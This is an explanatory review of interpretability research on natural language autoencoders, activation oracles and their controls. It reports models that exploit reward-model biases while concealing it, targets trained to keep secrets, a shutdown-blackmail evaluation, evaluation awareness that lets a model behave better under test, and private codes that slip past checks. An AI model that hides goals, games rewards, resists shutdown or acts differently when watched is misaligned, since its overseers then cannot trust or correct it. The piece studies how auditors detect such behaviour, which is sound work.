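Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow during training. Summarizing the text and removing contradictory claims each lowered the FVE substantially, but these changes also delete information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. When another model rewrote an explanation, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% as far as it would have if the explanation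 had been replaced with one for a different activation.

This is good evidence that the reconstructor uses the meaning of the explanations. However, a paraphrase of a false claim is still false, so these tests don't measure accuracy. They could also miss a code that gives ordinary words the wrong meanings. If the two models used "mirror" to mean a compass, the reconstruction might be just as good when a paraphrase said "looking glass" instead.

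### Editing a rabbit into a mouse

The explanations can also be used in an intervention. In the example of the rhyming couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description that mentioned a rabbit, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and the edited version through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. The difference, Δ, is a direction in activation space that should stand for the edit. They then steered the model along it at the line break:

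h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement did work on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

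Steering with the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. Its prompt asked for an odd number but also revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalized, and steering with the difference between the original and edited versions made odd answers much more common. Steering with a random direction had a weaker effect. However, small changes to the prompt alter Claude's behaviour, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

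These edits show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the output in the expected way. Šekrst and Geld accept this but question what the edits show about the original state. A direction that encodes "even numbers are penalized" might influence the model just as a sentence in the prompt would, whether the original state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards one answer.

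The edits also don't show that the other claims in an explanation are true. The explanation that mentioned the rabbit also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction only requires a description to pick out the right activation. It doesn't require the description to be right about what the activation does. Take two invented explanations of the activation at "bank" in text 1:

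- "The word 'bank' in a sentence about a canoe. The model is preparing to write about water."
- "The word 'bank' in a sentence about a canoe. The model is holding back words about money."

The reconstructor may need only the first sentence. If the second sentence doesn't change the reconstruction, both explanations get the same score. If it does, the explanation whose wording happens to produce a reconstruction closer to the activation scores better, and that may not be the true one. Steering the model, as in the previous section, could show which explanation is right.

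Denamganaï tested a simpler version of this argument, using only claims that can be checked against the input text. He scored each explanation by how similar the reconstructor's output was to the real activation. In the easy test, he compared an activation's explanation with explanations of activations from other conversations, and the activation's own explanation scored higher in all 320 comparisons. In the hard test, he compared the explanation with a copy in which one claim had been changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is compatible with the 50% expected from guessing.

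The judge had advantages that a human auditor lacks, since it trained with the verbalizer and could compare each reconstruction with the real activation. But the test also assumes that the original explanation is true. If the verbalizer had got a claim wrong before it was altered, the judge was choosing between two false claims, and its success rate would drift towards 50% even if the judge worked well. The paper covers a single NLA, and Denamganaï calls it a draft.

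### Grounded claims and true claims

Hiskias Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, from July 2026, makes the distinction measurable. Dingeto scores reconstruction by the cosine similarity between the real and the rebuilt activation, adjusted for chance:

r = (similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and mismatched activations, so a score of 0 means chance-level similarity and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

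To test a single claim, Dingeto changes it to a false alternative, leaves the rest of the explanation alone and measures how far *r* falls. The claim is **grounded** if the drop exceeds a threshold, and **true** if it is correct about the source text. In an invented example, the verbalizer explains the last token of text 3, "We fished from the muddy bank until dusk," by writing "People and a dog are fishing from a muddy bank at dawn."

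| Claim | Changed to | Drop in *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| fishing | painting | 0.20 | grounded and true |
| muddy | sandy | 0.00 | true but not grounded |
| dawn | noon | 0.15 | grounded but false |
| a dog | a cat | 0.00 | neither |

A good reconstruction isn't evidence for "muddy", even though the claim is correct, because "sandy" would have produced an equally good one. "Dawn" is more troubling because the reconstructor depends on the word, so deleting the claims that don't affect the score wouldn't remove it.

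Dingeto applied the test to a released verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B. Its explanations had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

Dingeto presents the 2% as a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In one control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the real share would be nearer 8%. The first model Dingeto tried for writing the edits often changed more than the intended claim, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The published figures use another model, which made clean edits 99.3% of the time.

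So what do the explanations contain that makes reconstruction possible? Dingeto altered whole explanations to find out:

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Hide function words, such as "the" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide content words | 0.04 |

The score stays high when the explanation is reworded but drops sharply when the content words are removed, so it seems to depend on the explanation's general meaning. The activation may not contain much else. Dingeto fitted probes, simple linear models that predict a fact directly from an activation, and they recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general subject. When a detail is missing from the activation, the verbalizer can only leave it out or guess.

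Dingeto tried to remedy this by rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, in two different ways. The reward went up both times, but the share of grounded claims in the independent audit didn't. The verbalizer had only learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that scored better.

### Private codes

It's hard to know exactly what an activation on ordinary text should contain, so Dingeto trained small models on invented stories that all follow one template. In each story, a name, a place and an object come before the token where the activation is recorded. An activity and an ending come after it, so the activation can't contain them.

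In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer's explanation of the activation described her as being at a market with a mirror, but still scored 0.94.

| Claim | True answer | Drop in *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 | true but not grounded |
| market | forest | 0.10 | grounded but false |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 | grounded but false |
| paints | juggles, later in the story | 0.14 | grounded but false |
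| finds a shell | finds a bead, later in the story | 0.00 | neither |

The verbalizer and the reconstructor used false words as signals. Even "paints" carried information, although the activity came too late in the story for the activation to contain it. Dingeto calls this a private code, and some form of it appeared in all five runs with standard training.

Dingeto exposed the code by training a second reconstructor without the verbalizer's output, so it couldn't have learned the private meanings shared by the verbalizer and the first reconstructor. With the second reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the parts of the story that carried codes fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23. True grounded claims stayed grounded, so the drop can't be explained by the second reconstructor being worse at reconstruction.

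It isn't clear how common such codes are outside this artificial setting. Dingeto attributes the low grounding of the released Qwen verbalizer mostly to details missing from the activation. But an independent reconstructor is a stricter check than a paraphrase, and without one, a high score from a jointly trained pair is weaker evidence.

### Training the target model instead

Dingeto's proposed remedy leaves the explainer alone and changes the model it explains. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the target model while it trains. They have to read chosen facts from its activations, and their error becomes part of the training loss:

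loss = language-modelling loss + *w* × prediction loss

This pushes the target to keep the chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. In the story setting, new verbalizers trained on such models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. The private codes disappeared, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. For the story about Mia, the explanation now correctly mentioned the forest and the compass, and changing either one lowered the score by about 0.3.

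The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on real text. With 64 chosen words, 44% of the words the verbalizer stated were in the text, compared with 6% for a comparison model without RECAP. Probes did much better than the verbalizer, ranking its true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for the comparison model. Dingeto concludes that an auditor should use the probe to check what the verbalizer writes.

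The probe was also better than the reconstruction score at detecting false words chosen to score well. Dingeto replaced a true word in an explanation with whichever false one gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the penalty a random false word would get, so the reconstruction score was almost useless for detecting the replacement. The probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95 on the RECAP model, but was at chance on the comparison model.

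RECAP has serious limits, most of which Dingeto states:

- Somebody has to choose the facts in advance. For words outside the chosen list, the probe had no advantage over the comparison model.
- Developers must build it into training, since it can't be added to a finished model whose weights no longer change.
- The effect wears off. After 250 steps of further training without the predictors, the probes' AUC for the chosen words fell from about 0.98 to about 0.83.
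- A fact can be stored in an activation without affecting what the model does. Patching the chosen content barely changed the model's behaviour.

Having to choose the facts is probably the greatest obstacle for an auditor, who may not know beforehand what a model is hiding. The experiments also used only small models, mostly with one run each.

A less demanding approach is to reward the verbalizer for getting facts right. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that adding this reward made explanations more truthful without losing the information needed for reconstruction. The results come from a single model, Qwen 3.6-27B. The reward is based only on exact matches with the text, so it can discourage invented names but can't check claims about the model's own reasoning.

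### Starting from false summaries

If reconstruction favoured true explanations, training should correct a verbalizer that starts out with false ones. An informal forum study tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by training one NLA in the usual way and another with deliberately false warm-start summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the claims in the explanations fitted the text.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
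|---|---|---|
| FVE from the summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims that fit the text, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims that fit the text, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs had almost the same FVE, although one wrote about ten times as many claims that fit the text. Reinforcement learning made the ordinary NLA less accurate, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same for the Claude models.

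However, the false summaries contained some truth, because Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. The last token appears to matter a great deal for reconstruction. Another NLA, trained only on the part of each summary about the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words may therefore account for most of the reconstruction accuracy that the false summaries achieved.

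Training removed text that did not help reconstruction. When every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 steps of training.

A follow-up in the comments replaced the summaries with quotations. The verbalizer was trained to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. It did this badly at first, and the round trip had an FVE of 0.19. After reinforcement learning the FVE rose to 0.67, about the same as for an ordinary NLA, but the quotations were mostly invented. For a text about a television network and two web developers, the verbalizer wrote a customer's story about finding a web developer, which ended on the correct last word.

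These quick experiments used one small, older model and a fifth of the usual training documents. They still show that very different kinds of text, including text that is mostly false, can reach a similar FVE.

### How the developers use the explanations

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Anthropic adopted this definition because nobody can directly check what an activation encodes. The introduction also warns that explanations can be wrong and that false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than false claims about the text. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes rather than trusting single claims, and they try to confirm their findings by other methods.

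In the technical paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that nothing in the objective requires an explanation to be related in meaning to the activation. They acknowledge that the verbalizer might infer things the activation doesn't contain. They expect the text would probably turn into a code with enough training, though they haven't seen this happen in their runs.

One of their cases shows that the explanations can still be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, which had looked like a possible trigger. This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint clues. The researchers confirmed this by searching the training data, where they found prompts translated into English alongside answers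 still in the original language.

Šekrst and Geld object that such confirmation is easiest to get where researchers need it least, because they have no comparable record of a model's hidden goals.

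## Tests with planted facts and controls for what the explainer knows

Nobody has a record of a model's hidden goals, but researchers can plant a goal or a fact in a target model and check whether an explainer finds it. Planted facts also help show whether a verbalizer got a correct answer from privileged information in the target's internals or from its own general knowledge.

Millicent Li and colleagues tried to find out which source verbalizers use. (They are not the group, led by Belinda Li, that trained explainers on Neuronpedia labels.) Under a strict definition, information is privileged only if neither the input text nor prompting the target can reveal it. Their slightly more lenient tests require only that the input text alone doesn't reveal the answer, so they include facts that the target would state if asked.

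### Two ways to question an activation

The study covers two methods that give the verbalizer a question along with the activation. In Patchscopes, by Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the verbalizer is an ordinary language model with no extra training. Researchers give it a prompt such as "The official currency of x" and replace "x" with the target's activation for the last token of a text. They repeat this at every layer of the verbalizer and count the question as correct if any of the outputs contains the answer, so the method gets 32 attempts per question with Llama-3.1-8B.

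The other method, by Alexander Pan and colleagues, trains the verbalizer on LatentQA, a collection of questions and answers about activations. The trained verbalizer receives one layer's activations for all the tokens in the text and answers once.

### A baseline with only the input text

Earlier studies had tested these methods on a benchmark whose questions concern something mentioned in the text. If the text is "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", the question might ask for the official currency. Li and colleagues put the same questions to the same language models, but gave them the text itself and no activations. These are the average accuracies over six tasks:

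| | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The baseline did at least as well as either verbalizer on average. With Llama, the LatentQA verbalizer was significantly better than the baseline on two tasks, naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and playing position, and significantly worse on one, naming where a food comes from. The Patchscopes scores also depended on how the program ran. Llama's average Patchscopes score rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the runs were sequential instead of parallel, but it was still well below the baseline.

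The baseline shows only that this benchmark can't distinguish between a verbalizer that reads "dollar" straight from the activation and a model that works it out from the text, because both get the same score. It doesn't prove that verbalizers ignore what the target has computed.

### Recovering the text from the activations

A verbalizer never receives the input text, so it can use the text to answer only if the activations contain that text. Li and colleagues checked whether they do by training separate models to reconstruct a text from its activations. With the activations of all the tokens, the reconstructions were almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU. With a single activation, they kept the structure of the text but lost the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" was reconstructed as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

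An ordinary Llama model then answered the benchmark questions from the reconstructed texts. It averaged 0.64 when the reconstruction used all the activations, the same as the LatentQA verbalizer. With one activation, it averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. A verbalizer could therefore do well on this benchmark by recovering the text, perhaps imperfectly, and answering from general knowledge.

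### PersonaQA

To rule out answers drawn from general knowledge, Li and colleagues trained target models on facts the verbalizers had never seen. Their dataset, PersonaQA, describes 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. The target learns these facts from invented biographies and interviews. It then reads only "My name is" and a name, and the verbalizer has to state the person's attributes.

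There are three versions. In the original, the attributes suit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version assigns the attributes at random, which makes him a skier from France. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, the names and attributes are all invented, such as a person from "Veloria" who plays "Zephyrball". These are the average accuracies over the six attributes with Llama:

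| | Input text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbalizers did best when they could guess the answer from the name, and failed completely when guessing was impossible. But the fantasy target had learned its facts. When prompted directly, it produced between 50% and 92% of the correct tokens, depending on the attribute.

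Patchscopes' score of 0.12 on the shuffled version comes mostly from sports and board games, which have few likely answers. Li and colleagues also had an ordinary model guess from the name alone, giving it the same 32 attempts as Patchscopes. The model scored 0.19 on both attributes, while Patchscopes scored 0.24 and 0.27, so most of Patchscopes' apparent success can be achieved without activations.

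The clearest evidence comes from scoring the same answers against the wrong labels. When the LatentQA verbalizer read activations from the shuffled target, it named the country the target had learned 3% of the time and the country from the original version, which suits the person's name, 94% of the time. An auditor who asked this verbalizer what the target had learned about Mohammad Aziz would almost certainly have received an answer based on the verbalizer's own knowledge.

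### A verbalizer that knows more than the target

Li and colleagues also tested the opposite mismatch, training a verbalizer on a larger fantasy world that the target had never encountered. A verbalizer that only translated the target's activations could do no better than guess about that world. This one still averaged 0.27 with LatentQA training, while Patchscopes averaged 0.37. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so random guessing would score roughly 0.10, and more with 32 attempts, but it is unlikely to explain LatentQA's score of 0.45 on favourite foods. The verbalizer apparently recognized the names and supplied the facts from its own training.

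In a related experiment, both models were trained on facts about this world, and the test used people who were not in the verbalizer's training data. The average scores were 0.24 for the LatentQA verbalizer and 0.35 for Patchscopes. These scores do not by themselves show successful reading, because the previous experiment produced similar scores with a target that had no information about this world.

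### What each control can detect

An invented example shows how the possible controls differ. Researchers teach a target model where 100 invented people live, with 20 people in each of five places. The surnames often hint at the answer, such as Reed for someone who lives on a riverbank. Two verbalizers each answer correctly 60% of the time, but one reads the home from the activation, while the other guesses from the surname alone.

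| Activations given to the verbalizer | Reads the home | Guesses from the surname |
|---|---|---|
| From the taught target | 60% | 60% |
| From the taught target, but for other people | 20% | 20% |
| From an untaught copy, for the same people | 20% | 60% |

An input-only baseline, which gets the surname as text, would also score 60%. That score would show that the test is too easy, but not which verbalizer is guessing.

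Both verbalizers fall to chance when given activations from other people. This control detects a verbalizer that ignores the activation and always gives the most common answer, but not one that guesses from the name, because the name changes along with the activation. The untaught copy distinguishes the two verbalizers because its activations contain the name but not the home. Shuffling the homes would also work, because surnames would no longer help a verbalizer guess them.

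When a verbalizer fails, a simple probe can show whether the activation contained the information. The score of 0 on PersonaQA-Fantasy doesn't show this, because the target model was given only a name and may not represent a favourite drink until the text calls for one. Li and colleagues trained a probe in the larger fantasy world, where it averaged 0.25 on people it hadn't trained on. So the activations probably contained some of the information, but the probe could recover little of it.

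The question can also suggest an answer. For the New Zealand coin, Li and colleagues told the LatentQA verbalizer that the currency "must be" a wrong one, and it replied that the currency "is indeed the Shekel". When they suggested the forint more hesitantly, the verbalizer corrected the mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw scores shift by about 10% in either direction when they reworded the questions to their own question-answering verbalizers. An NLA avoids this problem because its prompt is the same for every activation.

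Li and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters and mainly question-answering tasks, so larger models or other tasks might give different results. They also tried having Ministral read Llama's activations, which would have helped separate what each model knows. That mostly failed, possibly because the training was inadequate.

### A reply from activation oracles

A few months after the first version of that study, *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) repeated the shuffled test with better-trained verbalizers. These verbalizers, called activation oracles, are trained on a broad mix of about a million examples, in which they answer questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after an activation. Most classification examples supply only a single activation, because an oracle that gets a whole sequence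 can often just recover the text.

The original PersonaQA data wasn't public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 people. Each oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, not from the copy that learned the facts. Averaged over three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Many answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so a random guess would be right about 3% to 5% of the time.

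These gains are hard to explain without privileged information, since the oracles had never learned the facts and the shuffled names contain no clues to them. The gains contradict the view that a verbalizer can report only what it already knows. But at 14% accuracy, about six in seven answers are wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often answer even when confidence is low, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

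The target models may partly explain the poor results. They answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on reworded yes-or-no questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not encode the facts robustly. They also note that the probe in the earlier study scored only 25%, on a related dataset, so even a very good verbalizer might not score much higher.

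### Targets that keep a secret

PersonaQA targets will reveal their facts to anyone who asks. A harder test uses targets trained to conceal something. Karvonen and colleagues used three types, built by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues:

- Twenty models give hints about a secret word, as in the game Taboo, but never say it.
- Other models act on the user's gender but deny knowing it.
- One model follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction says.

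For the first type, researchers demanded the secret word from the target, recorded its activations while it deflected, and asked the oracle "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle also did better than these methods on gender. Karvonen and colleagues tuned the questions modestly, writing two for each task and keeping the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

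The oracles matched or beat the best methods that don't use the target's internals on only two of the three tasks. The strongest of those methods starts a sentence such as "The secret is" in the user's turn and has the target finish it. If that works, the secret isn't privileged in the strict sense, even if the target doesn't reveal it in ordinary conversation. For a practical audit, this comparison is as important as the input-only baseline, because prompting a model takes much less compute than training an oracle.

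### Neuron puzzles and functions with a known rule

Researchers can also test descriptions of features with neuron puzzles, which are invented records of activations with a known explanation. Someone chooses a rule, such as "the word 'bank' where it means the edge of a river", and writes down how strongly a neuron following it would respond to each token of some texts. The explainer gets the record in the same form as for a real neuron and has to work out the rule.

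OpenAI made a set of such puzzles for its GPT-2 study. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, used 19 of them to compare ways of showing activations to an explainer. OpenAI's prompt listed every token with its activation. The simplest alternative showed the normal text, then listed the most active tokens. Lee and colleagues used an embedding model to score each description by its similarity to the planted rule. The simpler prompt raised the average score from 0.856 to 0.866 with GPT-4 as the explainer, and from 0.842 to 0.850 with GPT-3.5. The standard errors were about 0.005, and the researchers describe the differences as borderline significant.

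A known answer is useful only if the score shows how close a description comes to it. In the same study, GPT-3.5's descriptions of random GPT-2 neurons had similarities of 0.82 to 0.85 with GPT-4's descriptions of the same neurons, although most such neurons have no good description. This suggests that the embedding model gives two short texts about neurons a high similarity almost regardless of content, so 0.86 may be only slightly above the lowest score any description would get. Comparing each description with the rule from a different puzzle would establish that lowest score, much as testing a verbalizer on activations from other people does.

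The explainer also can't get more data in a neuron puzzle. FIND, a benchmark that Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the fixed record with functions that an explainer can run. Some take numbers and others take text. The explainer can try an input, look at the output and revise its guess before describing the function in words or code. Because the benchmark's creators know each function exactly, they can check the description against it, including on inputs the explainer never tried.

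For instance, an invented function might return 8 for texts about riverbanks and 0 for everything else, except that it returns 3 for any text about fishing boats. An explainer that tries only rivers, banks and weather reports will miss the exception. Schwettmann and colleagues found that language models often described a function's general behaviour correctly but missed local details of this kind.

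Puzzles and invented functions are biased toward rules that people can put into words. An explainer that solves all of them may still do badly on real features, some of which may have no short description. These tests are mainly useful for exposing explainers that fail even when a correct answer is known to exist.

### An audit for a planted goal

In the most ambitious tests, researchers plant a hidden goal in the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted one such test by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which the target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores their answers. This target learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate and an aversion to advice to see a doctor. Further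 training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases in its answers and to conceal that it was exploiting them.

The auditor was an automated agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To control for what the explainer already knows, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a model that didn't know the paper describing this target. The agent could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to find the target's odd habits and establish that the target knew of them as documented biases of reward models.

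| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|
| None | agents could find the root cause |
| First stage only, with the invented documents | no benefit |
| All stages | higher success rate |

The researchers had not reliably seen success with earlier tools when there was no training data to search. In a typical case, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer and found explanations that mentioned known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It found features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea behind them.

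The NLA made no difference when agents could search only the first-stage data, because a search for "reward model" found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents did better with only this data than with data from all the stages. When they had data from the later stages, they mostly searched that, apparently because they expected misbehaviour to come from later training. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found.

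The verbalizer could have supplied some or all of this from its own knowledge, as the PersonaQA verbalizers did, instead of reading it from the target's activations. It started as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would test this.

There is some evidence against this explanation. When NLAs were trained on a later layer of the target, their explanations often mentioned specific biases but didn't mention reward models. This matches earlier work, which found the reward-model feature near the middle of the network but not in later layers. If the verbalizer drew only on its own memory, its explanations shouldn't depend on the layer in this way. The source of the information also matters less than usual for the audit, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so a fact stored in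 its initial weights is also a fact about the target.

The grading may slightly favour the NLA. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the agents' reports with a rubric from earlier work, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended to credit evidence from a model's internals. They adjusted the rubric until it agreed with their own verdicts on 22 reports, then used it unchanged for all runs. The extension seems reasonable, since an agent without training data can't present documents as evidence, but success rates under this rubric aren't comparable with earlier ones.

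### When nobody can observe the answer

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Auditors care about it because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Nobody can observe this recognition directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA's explanations responded to three changes that should make the model more or less likely to recognize a test.

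For each response by Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens. A grader read the explanations and flagged the response if at least one explanation indicated a test. "This is a safety evaluation context" counted, but a description of the exam's format did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

| Change | Expected flags | Result |
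|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of real use | more | above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for real coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from awareness | more or fewer | as expected on all six evaluations |
| More realistic prompts | fewer | equal or lower on all 11 evaluations |

The 4% is 2 of 50 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and in both the user was discussing how to design evaluations. On 7 of the 10 evaluations above 5%, the model never mentioned a test in its own words, so reading its responses would have revealed nothing. But with only 50 sessions, the true rate in ordinary use could be as high as 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

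The objection from the input-only baseline applies to the first and last rows of the table. One exam question gave laboratory measurements and asked which of four compounds they came from. The more realistic version began "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab". That wording makes the question look less like an exam to the target, but it would have the same effect on a verbalizer that recovers the text from the activation and classifies it independently. Some explanations named the benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that a verbalizer with one activation has less opportunity for such inferences than a model that reads the whole text.

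Steering is a better check in this respect because the prompt stays the same. The researchers found a direction by comparing activations from a prompt that told the model it was being tested with those from a similar prompt that didn't. The number of flags rose when they added this direction and fell when they subtracted it. However, the direction may represent the topic of testing rather than the model's belief that it is being tested. The experiment therefore confirms that the NLA can report something planted that relates to testing, which isn't quite the same as detecting a belief that arose naturally.

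Together, the three changes are good evidence that the number of flags rises and falls with awareness, because each alternative hypothesis fits only some of the results. They don't show that the measure is calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't necessarily mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The rate depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. If each explanation independently has a 0.45% chance of mentioning a test, using 50 explanations per response flags 1 − 0.9955⁵⁰ = 20% of responses, and using 100 flags 36%, even though the model's beliefs are the same.

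The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether the model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. This was the only evaluation where the model mentioned a test in more than 5% of responses, yet the NLA flagged fewer responses than that, partly because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand often miss the relevant sentence. But even the explanations for tokens next to that sentence didn't mention a test. A low rate of flagged responses is therefore weak evidence that the model thought the situation was real.
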